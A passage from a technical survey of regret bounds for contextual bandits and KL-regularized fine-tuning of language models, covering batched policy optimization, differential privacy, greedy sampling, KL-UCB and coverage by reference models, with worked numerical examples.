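Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' negative result for Boltzmann exploration does not apply to vanilla policy optimization either. In the million-round example, the strength η·t stays below their threshold of 2·log t for about the first 400,000 rounds. Attias and colleagues also note that their policy depends on the sum of all past predictors, while the Boltzmann rule uses only the current averages and so can change abruptly when one of those averages does.

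### Updating in batches

Refitting the predictor and changing the policy every round takes a lot of computation, so Attias and colleagues also analyze a version that works in epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each epoch after the first, this version fits a predictor to the data from the previous epoch alone, then discards those data. It uses one policy throughout each epoch. A run of a million rounds has 20 epochs and needs 19 regressions.

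The policy for an epoch of B rounds is the average of the B policies that the learner would pass through if it started from the uniform policy and repeatedly applied the exponential update with the same predictor. To sample from this average in each round, the learner draws a whole number K from 0 to B − 1 at random and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−η·K·predicted loss). It evaluates only one predictor on the current context, once for each action.

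When K is small the choice is nearly uniform, and when K is large it is nearly greedy. Averaging over K changes the shape of the probabilities. If the strength η·K ranges evenly from 0 to 50, actions with predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 get probabilities of about 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. These are very close to the probabilities under inverse gap weighting with γ = 50, and far from those under a fixed strength of 50. Attias and colleagues prove that the inverse of an action's probability is at most

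e·A·(1 + B·η·predicted gap)

so it grows only linearly with the gap, as it does in FALCON. Their proof for the batched version can therefore follow Simchi-Levi and Xu's induction over epochs instead of the argument about slow starvation.

The batched algorithm has the same optimal rate and much smaller constants. In the million-round example, its regret bound is about 16 million, which is looser than OPO-CMAB's but about 145 times smaller than the unbatched version's. The bound falls below the number of rounds after about 270 million rounds. The improvement over the unbatched version is a little surprising, because the batched learner discards most of its data. At the end of the run, it relies on a predictor fitted to the 262,144 rounds of the second-to-last epoch.

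Using each batch only once also makes it possible to protect users' data with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. A privacy parameter ε caps that change at a factor of exp(ε), so a smaller ε is stricter. Attias and colleagues replace least squares with a suitably randomized regression, and publish the predictors and policies but not the contexts, actions or losses. Each record enters only one regression, so the whole sequence of published policies is as private as a single regression. For a finite class, the regret bound grows by a factor of order 1 + 1/√ε. With the constants in the proof, ε = 1 raises the main term by about 18%. The method they analyze would be slow for a large class. In *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization*, He and Zhou (2025) had already studied how much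 data private policy optimization needs, under assumptions that include coverage by a base policy and feedback on two actions per context.

### Where the bonus still helped

Attias and colleagues tested the batched algorithm on 100 classification datasets from OpenML, with between 1,000 and 89,640 examples and between 2 and 10 classes. The task was the same as in Levy and Mansour's experiments. The comparison included SquareCB, FastCB, RegCB, AdaCB and LinUCB, as well as a policy-optimization method with a bonus. LinUCB is an older method that adds a confidence bonus to linear predictions. Attias and colleagues ran every algorithm with the same doubling epochs, both without privacy and at four privacy levels from ε = 8 to ε = 1.

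The method with the bonus had a lower average loss than each competing bandit algorithm on roughly 70% to 95% of the datasets. Without privacy, vanilla policy optimization performed about as well as the remaining algorithms, the best of which, by a small margin, was AdaCB. With privacy, it matched SquareCB and FastCB and beat LinUCB, RegCB and AdaCB. The last three probably fell behind because they rely on confidence widths, which the privacy noise also distorts.

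Attias and colleagues conclude that a bonus can remain useful even though the regret guarantee doesn't need it. That may be right, but their experiments don't isolate the bonus. Their theoretical batched method with a bonus was too slow, so they tested a faster variant that replays the predictors from all earlier epochs, weighting each in proportion to its epoch's length. The vanilla method used only the latest predictor. The bonus variant also acted on the final policy of its replay, while the vanilla method acted on an average that includes nearly uniform policies. Either difference could account for part of the bonus variant's advantage, since that variant used more data and could explore less.

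The tuning adds to the doubt. For each dataset and privacy level, the team reported the settings with the lowest average loss over ten runs. One of the three bonus scales they tried keeps the bonus below 0.02 for the first thousand rounds, so some of the selected runs may have had almost no bonus. The team also tried 120 combinations of settings for the bonus method, compared with 50 for the vanilla method. But AdaCB had 320 and still did worse than the bonus method, so the number of combinations can't fully explain the bonus method's better results.

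The vanilla runs also used much larger learning rates than the theorem allows. The team set the rate to a multiple of min{1/A, 1/√(A·B)}, where B is the epoch length, and tuned the multiple over values from 2 to 512. For long epochs and a class of a million functions, the theorem's rate corresponds to a multiple of about 0.03. The experiments show that the averaged exponential policy is a competitive design, but they don't test the slow updates the theory depends on.

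### Limits of the result

Attias and colleagues say their guarantees depend on stochastic contexts, realizability and exact policy updates. The contexts must come from a fixed distribution because the proof uses accuracy on past contexts to predict accuracy on future ones. SquareCB can handle contexts that an adversary chooses, but it needs an online oracle. Without realizability, the bound on the squared errors no longer holds as stated, and the paper gives no version for a class that is only approximately right. An exact update multiplies the probability of every action in every context by the prescribed factor. An algorithm can do this by storing its predictors, but a gradient step on a neural network only approximates it. Attias and colleagues suggest that extensions to problems with several steps may need modified updates or additional exploration.

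The paper is a preprint dated 29 September 2026, and no independent check or criticism seems to have appeared by early October. The team says it used generative AI for several tasks, including checking and developing mathematical arguments, and takes responsibility for the result. The proof for the unbatched algorithm is a few pages long and uses little more than induction and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so a serious error would probably be easy to find.

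## What does the KL penalty toward a reference model change?

When developers fine-tune a language model, they usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. With this penalty in the objective, several algorithms have regret of order log T, far below the √T of an ordinary contextual bandit. But this regret is measured against the best policy for the penalized objective, which can earn less reward than the best policy overall. If regret is measured by reward alone, it is again of order √T.

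### The penalized optimum

Let π0 be the reference model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The penalized value of a policy π is

J(π) = average over x of [Σₐ π(a | x)·r(x, a) − λ·KL(π, π0)]

where, in each context, KL(π, π0) = Σₐ π(a | x)·log(π(a | x) / π0(a | x)). The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as π shifts probability to responses that are rare under π0. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give one reason for the penalty. Without it, a model may learn to fill its responses with bold words or emoji because a learned reward happens to favor them.

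The best policy for this objective has a simple formula. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and renormalizes:

π*(a | x) = π0(a | x)·exp(r(x, a)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. In context x, the penalized value of any policy π is then

λ·log Z(x) − λ·KL(π, π*)

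Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique optimum.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, their rewards are 0 and 1, and λ = 0.5. The factor exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, so the weights are 0.7 and 2.22, which normalize to probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76. This policy has an expected reward of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.22, so its penalized value is 0.54. Always giving the better response would raise the reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to 0.60, for a value of 0.40. The penalized optimum therefore gives the worse response about a quarter of the time.

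The substitution also shows that the one-round penalized regret, J(π*) − J(π), is exactly λ times the average of KL(π, π*). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) points out that this regret reaches zero only when the learner reproduces the whole distribution π*, so knowing which response is best is not enough.

### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose the learner in the example underestimates the better response's reward as 0.9 and uses the penalized optimum for that estimate. The better response then has a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.76. Expected reward falls by 0.038, but the penalty also falls, by 0.036, because the policy has moved closer to the reference model. The penalized regret is therefore about 0.002. If the estimate is 0.8, the regret is about 0.008, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret.

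This happens because the penalized value is smooth around its maximum, where its slope is zero. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper turns the idea into a general inequality. If the learner uses the penalized optimum for an estimated reward r̂, then

penalized regret ≤ (1/λ) · (average over x of Σₐ π′(a | x)·(r̂(x, a) − r(x, a))²)

where π′ is the penalized optimum for some reward function between r̂ and r.

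Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, and a small error in estimated reward can make the learner switch to another. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner underestimates the first by 0.06 and overestimates the second by 0.06. It then picks the second and loses 0.1 in reward, almost as much as the two errors combined.

With n samples, the error in an estimated reward is typically of order 1/√n. The regret of one round is therefore of order 1/√n without a penalty and 1/(λ·n) with one. Over T rounds, the total regret is of order √T without the penalty and (log T)/λ with it. This comparison assumes that the learner collects enough data on the responses it needs to judge, and much of the proofs is devoted to showing that it does.

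### Two rounds of data collection

The 2024 analysis relies on the reference model for that data. In the first stage of its algorithm, the learner samples responses from π0, fits a reward function to their scores and computes the penalized optimum for that function. In the second stage, it samples more responses from this intermediate policy, refits the reward function to all the data and computes the final policy.

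The analysis measures coverage by D², the smallest number such that, for any two functions in F, their squared difference at any prompt-response pair is at most D² times its average under π0. If D² is small, two functions that agree on the reference model's typical responses must nearly agree everywhere. For rewards linear in d features, a well-chosen reference policy can have D² of order d.

The number of samples needed for a penalized regret of ε is then of order

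- D²·log|F| / λ² in the first stage;
- log|F| / (λ·ε) in the second.

The first stage reduces the error in every predicted reward to about λ. This keeps the probabilities under the intermediate policy within a constant factor of those under any policy used later in the proof. The second stage therefore collects data on the responses the final policy is likely to produce, and its sample size doesn't depend on D².

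With D² = 10, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first stage needs 1,000 samples and the second 10,000, ignoring log|F| and constants. Without a penalty, the usual 1/ε² rate would require a million. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for λ below 1/4 and small ε, every algorithm needs at least the smaller of log|F|/(λ·ε) and log|F|/ε² samples on some problem, up to a constant. The penalty thus improves the rate only when the target ε is smaller than λ.

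A learner can also get the 1/ε rate from a fixed dataset. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, for any reward function with values in [0, 1], the penalized optimum gives each response between exp(−1/λ) and exp(1/λ) times its reference probability. If all n samples come from π0, least squares has an average squared error of order log|F|/n on the reference model's responses. Multiplying by exp(1/λ) bounds the error on the final policy's responses, so the inequality above limits the penalized regret to order exp(1/λ)·log|F| / (λ·n). But at λ = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Wu and colleagues also prove a 1/ε rate for a fixed dataset that only has to cover one policy's responses, rather than every policy's.

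### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage condition by adding an exploration bonus. In each round, their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward function r̂ to all past data by least squares. It then samples from

π0(a | x)·exp((r̂(x, a) + b(x, a))/λ), renormalized

where b is a bonus for pairs of context and action whose rewards are still uncertain. The uncertainty of a pair is

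U(x, a) = the largest value, over f and g in F, of |f(x, a) − g(x, a)| / √(c + Σₛ (f(xₛ, aₛ) − g(xₛ, aₛ))²)

where s runs over past rounds and c is a small constant. It is large if two functions that agree on the past data can still disagree about the new pair. The bonus is U times a factor that depends on log|F|, capped at 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalized regret is at most of order

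(1/λ)·d·log(|F|·T/δ)

Here |F| is the number of candidate reward functions (N in the paper). The eluder dimension d is the largest possible sum of min{1, U²} over T rounds. Roughly, it counts how often new data can differ sharply from what the learner predicts. With A actions and no contexts, d is of order A·log T.

The bonus also solves a problem in the proof. The squared-error inequality involves an intermediate policy π′, which the learner never uses and so has no data from. With high probability, the bonus makes every predicted reward at least as high as the true one. In that case, the bound is largest when π′ is the learner's own policy, so the proof can replace π′ with that policy, which does collect data. The one-round regret is then at most 4/λ times the expected squared bonus, and the definition of d limits the sum of these squares. Earlier proofs summed the bonuses without squaring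 them, which gives order √T.

The eluder dimension d can be very large even when log|F| is small. Suppose F contains the function that is zero everywhere and a million others, each of which predicts a reward of 1 for a single prompt-response pair and 0 for all others. Then log|F| is about 14, but observing a reward of 0 on some of the million pairs doesn't rule out a reward of 1 on any other, so d is about a million in a long enough run. The optimal rate for ordinary contextual bandits depends on A and log|F| but not on d.

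For bandits without contexts, the known upper and lower bounds nearly match. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that a version of KL-UCB has penalized regret of order A·(log T)²/λ when λ is at least √(A/T). The 2025 bound scales with A² in this setting. They also proved a lower bound of order (A/λ)·log(λ²·T/A), so for a fixed λ the two bounds differ only by a factor of log T. For smaller λ, both bounds are of order √(A·T), up to logarithmic factors.

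The factor A remains because the penalized optimum gives every action positive probability. With a strong penalty toward a uniform reference, each probability is of order 1/A, so the learner has to estimate every reward, including the low ones. In the lower-bound problems, half of the actions have rewards slightly above or below 1/2. After t rounds, the smallest difference Δ that the learner can detect is about √(A/t). Each mistake of this size adds about Δ²/(λ·A) to the round's regret, so of order A mistakes add about A/(λ·t). Summing over rounds gives the logarithm.

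With ten actions and a million rounds, regret changes from logarithmic to square-root at a λ of about 0.003. Ji and colleagues simulated four actions for a million rounds, both without a penalty and with λ between 0.002 and 0.2, and recorded the worst regret over many gap sizes. Regret grew like √T without a penalty, but with one its growth slowed over the run, and more so for larger λ.

### Can the learner do without the bonus?

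Greedy sampling leaves out the bonus and samples from the penalized optimum for the current estimate r̂. This policy is still random and resembles Boltzmann exploration with a constant strength of 1/λ, except that it starts from the reference probabilities.

Wu and colleagues gave the first logarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling, for a learner that sees comparisons between responses. Their bound contains the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed it and covered numerical scores too. For scores, they proved that the penalized regret is at most of order

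(1/λ)·exp(2/λ)·log T·log(|F|·T/δ)

The proof uses the fact that, for rewards in [0, 1], the probabilities any two penalized optima assign to an action differ by at most a factor of exp(2/λ). The squared error under the intermediate policy π′ is therefore at most exp(2/λ) times the error under any earlier policy. Least squares keeps the total error under all the earlier policies to order log(|F|·T/δ), so the average after t rounds is at most of order log(|F|·T/δ)/t. Summing 1/t over the rounds gives log T. The reference model provides all the exploration, because an action's probability never falls below exp(−1/λ) times its reference probability.

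That minimum can be very small. In the earlier two-action problem, one action always gives 1/2, and the better one gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, the learner has tried each action once, and the better action gave 0. With λ = 0.5, greedy sampling still chooses the better action 27% of the time, so it soon corrects the estimate. With λ = 0.05, it takes about 22,000 rounds on average to try that action again, and with λ = 0.01, about 5 × 10²¹. A learner with a weak penalty therefore has nearly the same problem as a purely greedy learner.

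The example with reference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 shows what a developer has to trade off:

| λ | Probability of the better response under π* | Reward that π* loses per round | exp(2/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

When the guarantee for greedy sampling is strong, the policy it learns falls well short of the maximum reward. At λ = 0.1, the policy is nearly optimal, but the bound is uninformative for a run of a million rounds.

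Wang and colleagues compare this bound with their bound for KL-UCB, which is of order d/λ or √(d·T), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The greedy bound is better when exp(2/λ)·log T is below d, which requires a strong penalty or a class with a large eluder dimension. They also ran both algorithms for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate functions, with λ between 0.0005 and 2. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, and KL-UCB did better when the penalty was weak. This fits the theory, but we can't tell from such a small problem where the crossover would lie for a larger one.

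So greedy sampling is enough for logarithmic penalized regret at any fixed λ. The exponential factor can reflect real regret, as in the two-action example, but getting stuck this way may be rare when the reference model already favors good responses.

### Converting back to reward

All of these bounds are on regret relative to π*. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalized regret might not have optimal ordinary regret. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be.

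Choose any comparison policy, such as the one that always gives the best response, and let κ be its average KL divergence from π0. Its penalized value is its expected reward minus λ·κ. Since π* has the highest penalized value, J(π*) is at least this large. The learner's penalized value, in turn, is at most its expected reward. Combining these facts and summing over T rounds gives

ordinary regret ≤ penalized regret + λ·κ·T

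The last term can be nearly tight. Suppose π0 gives the best response a small probability p, and all other responses are worse by λ·log(1/p), which equals λ·κ. The penalized optimum then gives the best response a probability of about one half, so it loses about λ·κ/2 in every round.

For KL-UCB, write L for log(|F|·T/δ) and ignore constants. The right-hand side becomes

d·L/λ + λ·κ·T

A large λ makes learning fast but the target poor, and a small λ does the reverse. The two terms are equal when λ = √(d·L/(κ·T)), and their sum is then

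2·√(κ·d·T·L)

The regret bound again grows with the square root of T, with κ·d in place of the A in the optimal rate for ordinary contextual bandits. No algorithm can avoid this dependence on T, because the lower bound for ordinary regret applies whatever objective the algorithm optimizes internally.

Even with the KL term, the regret bound still depends on the number of actions, A, when the actions are unrelated, because d is then of order A·log T. If the reference policy is also uniform, κ is log A, and the regret bound is √(A·T) up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary bandit. For richer classes, d can be far larger than A, as in the class with a million candidate functions. The conversion can improve on the dependence on A only if the class lets the learner generalize between actions. Such generalization matters a great deal when every possible text is an action.

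The penalty may not help in this calculation. KL-UCB also has the √(d·T) bound, which doesn't depend on λ, so a developer who cares only about reward could set λ near zero and get ordinary regret of order √(d·T·L). Choosing λ as above does better only when κ is below roughly 1. If the comparison policy always gives the best response, κ is the average of log(1/π0(best response | x)), which is below 1 if the reference model already gives the best response more than about 37% of the time. In that case, the penalty encodes useful prior knowledge. Otherwise, these bounds give no reason to expect it to reduce ordinary regret.

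The conversion gives a much weaker bound for greedy sampling. The bound is below T only if exp(2/λ) is below T, so λ must be at least about 2/log T. The term λ·κ·T is then of order κ·T/log T. For a million rounds, the bound allows an average loss of about 0.14·κ per round, and this average shrinks only as fast as 1/log T.

Kang partly avoids this drawback by separating how the learner collects data from how it uses the result. The learner still samples responses greedily under the penalty, but Kang measures regret only on the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. Under certain conditions, the total regret measured this way stays below a constant however long the run lasts. With a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the expected regret falls exponentially in n.

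The main condition is that, for every reward function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt scores higher than all others by at least some fixed margin. Kang defends the margin as a difference large enough to matter to users. But near-ties between responses would make the margin too small to be useful, and they also weaken the gap-dependent bounds for ordinary bandits. The result also fits a system that searches for the highest-scoring response better than one that samples from the fine-tuned model, because the penalty keeps poor responses possible and sampling can still produce them.

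### What the algorithms have to compute

KL-UCB, greedy sampling and the two-stage method compute a new policy directly from π0 and the estimated reward each time they refit the reward function. The exponential update instead starts from the current policy, so these three methods are not policy optimization in the sense of the earlier algorithms.

Vanilla policy optimization applies exponential weights to the sum of all past predictions, so its policy after t rounds is the KL-penalized optimum for the average prediction so far, with a uniform reference policy and λ = 1/(η·t). In the million-round example for that algorithm, η was about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, so λ falls to 1 after about 16,000 rounds and to 0.016 by the end. Because the penalty shrinks, the policy can approach the ordinary optimum. If a developer keeps λ fixed in fine-tuning, the gap between π* and the best policy remains however long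 training lasts.

The theorems also assume that the learner can compute the penalized optimum exactly. The 2024 paper calls this step a policy improvement oracle and suggests approximating it by methods such as rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws responses from π0 and accepts each with probability exp((r̂ − 1)/λ), stopping at the first acceptance. The accepted response is an exact sample from the penalized optimum, and the method never has to list all possible texts. In the example with λ = 0.5, it takes about 2.5 draws on average to get an accepted response. With λ = 0.1, the average can be up to 22,000 if nearly all responses have predicted rewards close to zero. KL-UCB also needs the bonus for each candidate response, which requires finding the two functions in F that disagree most, and this is hard when F is a class of neural networks.

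Fine-tuning usually adjusts the network by a limited number of gradient steps, which may not reach the penalized optimum. If the resulting policy falls short of π* by 0.001 in every round, its penalized regret is 1,000 after a million rounds and grows linearly with T. For regret to stay logarithmic, the optimization error would have to shrink about as fast as 1/t, along with the error in the reward estimates.

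## Do the bounds say anything when an action is a whole response?

Applied directly to a language model, the optimal bound √(A·T·log|F|) is uninformative because A, the number of possible responses, is far larger than T, the number of rounds in any training run. Useful bounds replace A with something smaller, such as the number of features that determine the reward, or the number of samples the reference model needs to produce a good response. Each replacement needs an assumption that the general theory does not require.

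### 10⁵⁰⁰ responses

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are A = 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Regret over T rounds can't exceed T, and √(A·T) is below T only when T exceeds A, so the bound is vacuous for the first 10⁵⁰⁰ rounds. Shorter responses hardly help, since there are already 10¹⁵ possible responses of three tokens.

Vanilla policy optimization would do no better than its bound. It starts from the uniform policy, which generates random tokens. With a million rounds and a million functions, its prescribed learning rate would be below 10⁻²⁵², so the policy would still be generating random tokens at the end.

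In Levy and Mansour's proof for OPO-CMAB, updating the policy gradually adds at most √(2·T·log A) to the regret. With A = 10⁵⁰⁰ responses, log A is only about 1,151, so this term is about 48,000 over a million rounds, or 0.05 per round. The bonuses make the bound useless because their total grows with A itself. An exponential update can shift probability among that many responses fairly quickly once it has good predictions, but a learner that has to try every response can't get those predictions.

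### What the lower bound leaves open

The lower bound of Agarwal and colleagues is a worst-case result and does not imply that learning is impossible here. Its hard problems use a class F with a separate function for every possible choice of the good action, so a learner that sees a low reward for one response learns almost nothing about the others. Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (2023) calls problems with very many actions "minimax intractable", which also refers to the worst case.

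Limiting the size of F does not exclude such problems. A class with one function per text has log|F| of about 1,151, and 1,661 binary parameters are enough to index that many functions, far fewer than a neural network has. Whether such problems are excluded depends on whether the class contains functions that single out one arbitrary text.

For example, suppose every function in F depends only on the prompt and the final answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 10⁵⁰⁰ texts then fall into about 1,000 groups, and texts in the same group have equal rewards, so the learner can treat each group as one action. With a million functions and a million rounds, √(A·T·log|F|) is about 118,000, or 0.12 per round, ignoring constants. The assumption is reasonable for a checker that uses only the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not for a reward model that scores the whole response.

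### Rewards that depend on a few features

A more common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. Each score then gives information about all d weights, and so about responses the learner has never tried. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes XPO, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to DPO. XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² scored responses to come within ε of the best KL-penalized value, however many responses are possible. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about a million scored responses, ignoring constants and logarithms.

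Such a model can represent a neural network in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a deep network behaves roughly this way, though they treat the linear case mainly as a starting point. Choosing which response to try is also difficult. Earlier exploration methods either go through all possible responses or, like XPO, must solve an optimization problem that has no known efficient solution method.

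One could instead assume that similar actions have similar rewards, as theorists do when an action is a number such as a price or a dose. This assumption works less well for text under any obvious measure of similarity, because changing one digit can turn a correct proof or program into a wrong one.

### A less demanding comparison

Another approach keeps the class F general but measures regret against a weaker benchmark. Zhu and Mineiro fix a base distribution μ over actions and a number h between 0 and 1. Their benchmark is the best policy that gives no action more than 1/h times its probability under μ. If good actions are extremely rare under μ, this policy can't concentrate on them.

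Their algorithm adapts inverse gap weighting. In each round, the learner

1. finds the action b with the lowest predicted loss;
2. draws one action a from μ;
3. takes a with probability 1 / (1 + h·γ·(f̂(x, a) − f̂(x, b))), and otherwise takes b.

For a suitable γ, the expected regret against the benchmark is at most √(4·T·E/h), where E is the online regression oracle's total excess squared error, which is of order log|F| for a finite class. Here 1/h replaces A. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) had already obtained the rate √(T/h) for smoothed policies, but its benchmark spreads out each action in a fixed way, whereas Zhu and Mineiro allow any distribution that respects the cap.

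They tested a version that adapts to an unknown h on 10,025 captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest. Each caption was an action, and the learner saw only ratings, not the text. Since 54 captions shared the lowest possible loss, the effective number of actions was about 10,025/54, or 186. Over 100,000 rounds, the algorithm did about as well as the best earlier method.

A learner can have low regret against the weaker benchmark and still do much worse than the optimal action. Zhu and Mineiro describe a linear problem in which the one optimal action has a feature that no other action has. A linear method can find that action, while the best smoothed policy may do arbitrarily worse. Making h tiny doesn't solve this, because the regret bound grows as h shrinks. The algorithm's first step is also hard for text, since it requires finding the response with the best predicted score among 10⁵⁰⁰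 responses.

### Coverage by the reference model

A uniform μ would be useless for text, but the reference model is a much better base distribution. It already puts nearly all its probability on readable text, and often a fair amount on good answers. Zhu and Mineiro use the same μ in every context, but their proof treats each context separately, so it should also work with π0(· | x).

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly once in 1,000 samples, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. A policy that samples from the reference model but keeps only correct responses gives each of them 1,000 times its reference probability, so it respects the cap when h = 0.001. This policy is always correct, so the weaker benchmark here matches the best possible policy. If this holds for every prompt, and E equals log|F| for a million functions, the regret bound over a million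 rounds is about 235,000, or 0.24 per round. That is high but still informative, because regret can't exceed 1 per round.

The KL divergence of this policy from the reference model is just as easy to compute. Every response it can produce has a probability ratio of 1,000, so

KL(π, π0) = Σₐ π(a | x)·ln 1,000 = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9

The number of possible texts does not appear. The following table gives the same quantities for other success rates:

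| Probability of a correct response | Average draws until the first one | KL divergence | Chance that 16 draws include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29 | 3.4 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.6% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 20.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1,151 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹⁹ |

If the exponential update starts from the reference model instead of the uniform policy, the standard analysis replaces log A with the KL divergence in the regret term for gradual updating. For a success rate of one in 1,000, that term falls from 48,000 to about 3,700 over a million rounds. The number of draws needed to find a correct response, however, grows exponentially with the divergence. Neither of the 2026 proofs for policy optimization covers a start from the reference model, so they don't show that 1,000 can replace A in the rest of the bound.

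A small KL divergence does not remove the need for structure either. The value 6.9 would serve as κ when converting penalized regret to ordinary regret, but that bound also contains the eluder dimension d, which can be as large as the number of responses. The coverage coefficient D² used by Zhao and colleagues can also be very large. It is large when functions can agree on typical responses but disagree elsewhere. If F contains, for each text, a function that rewards only that text, then D² is at least 10⁵⁰⁰ for any reference model, because some text must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

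### When the reference model almost never succeeds

Policy gradients have a guarantee that depends directly on coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study prompts with exactly one correct response. They assume that a linear scoring rule on known features prefers each correct next token to the alternatives by a margin γ. Their learner samples responses from a policy such as the base model, and updates only when a response is correct. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the learner can raise that probability to 1 − ε with on the order of

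(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored responses, up to logarithmic factors. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this is about 110,000. The 1/α arises because only one sample in 1,000 leads to an update. If the learner sampled tokens uniformly, 1/α would be 10⁵⁰⁰ again.

A model may solve some prompts half the time and others never. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the average error after training depends on how the base model's success probabilities are distributed over prompts. If the base model does little better than random tokens on some prompts, removing the remaining error can take a number of scores exponential in the length of the response. In their simulation, the average error fell at first and then stopped improving.

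In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) saw similar behavior in real models. They rewarded a model only if its output contained a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The second model was also smaller, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. But the team also fine-tuned models beforehand to change the starting probability. Models fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often learned quickly, and models fine-tuned to avoid it failed.

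A sample of 16 responses would include the quotation about 8% of the time, so a longer run or larger samples might have succeeded, and the failure at 0.5% doesn't establish a fixed threshold. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that nobody knows the minimal conditions reinforcement learning requires, although coverage is necessary for the simpler method of drawing N responses and keeping the best. It also distinguishes coverage of whole texts from coverage of answers. When only the final answer counts, coverage depends on the total probability of all texts that end in it, which can be large even if each text is extremely unlikely.

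### Few scores, many samples

A linear reward lets a learner manage with few scores even if the reference model has poor coverage. Foster and colleagues show that it may still need a great deal of computation. They count two things separately: how many responses the learner has scored, and how many it samples from a model. Let C be the largest factor by which the KL-penalized optimum π* raises the probability of any response above its reference probability. They prove that, when the number of features is large enough, an algorithm may have to draw on the order of

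min(C, exp(1/(2λ)))

samples, unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible responses.

In the problems behind this result, one hidden response has a high reward, but the reference model rarely produces it. The learner can see a response's features only after sampling it. The learner can find the hidden response by sampling from the reference model, which takes about C draws. It can also try other policies in the class, but almost all of them make the hidden response just as rare, and the number to try grows exponentially with d.

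For the prompt that the reference model answers correctly once in 1,000 samples, C is about 957 at λ = 0.1, and π* is correct 96% of the time. At λ = 0.2, C falls to 129, but π* is then correct only 13% of the time. A policy that was always correct would incur a penalty of 0.2 × 6.9, or about 1.4, which is more than the reward.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that nearly achieves both goals. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference model but requests scores only when the difference between a pair's features is unlike those it has already collected. It can therefore draw thousands of responses while requesting few scores. It then repeatedly fits a reward function and uses rejection sampling from the reference model to draw responses with high predicted reward, ignoring predictions for unfamiliar features.

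"Efficient" again means polynomial. With 100 features, λ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and C = 957, Foster and colleagues' formulas give about 10⁷ scores and 10¹⁹ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sample count grows with the square of the number of scores, and they leave open whether it can be improved.

Changing only the training objective would not be enough to get both guarantees. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can be efficient in both respects while drawing every response it scores from a policy in the linear class. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering samples as it generates them. The impossibility result concerns worst-case problems, so it doesn't show that adding a bonus to the training objective fails on ordinary prompts.

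### Many good responses

A large number of actions has been an obstacle so far, but it can also help if many of the actions are good. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies a bandit with m actions and no contexts. Each action has its own unknown probability of success, drawn independently from a prior distribution. Overman and Bayati assume that the share of actions with a success probability within ε of 1 is roughly proportional to ε, as when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

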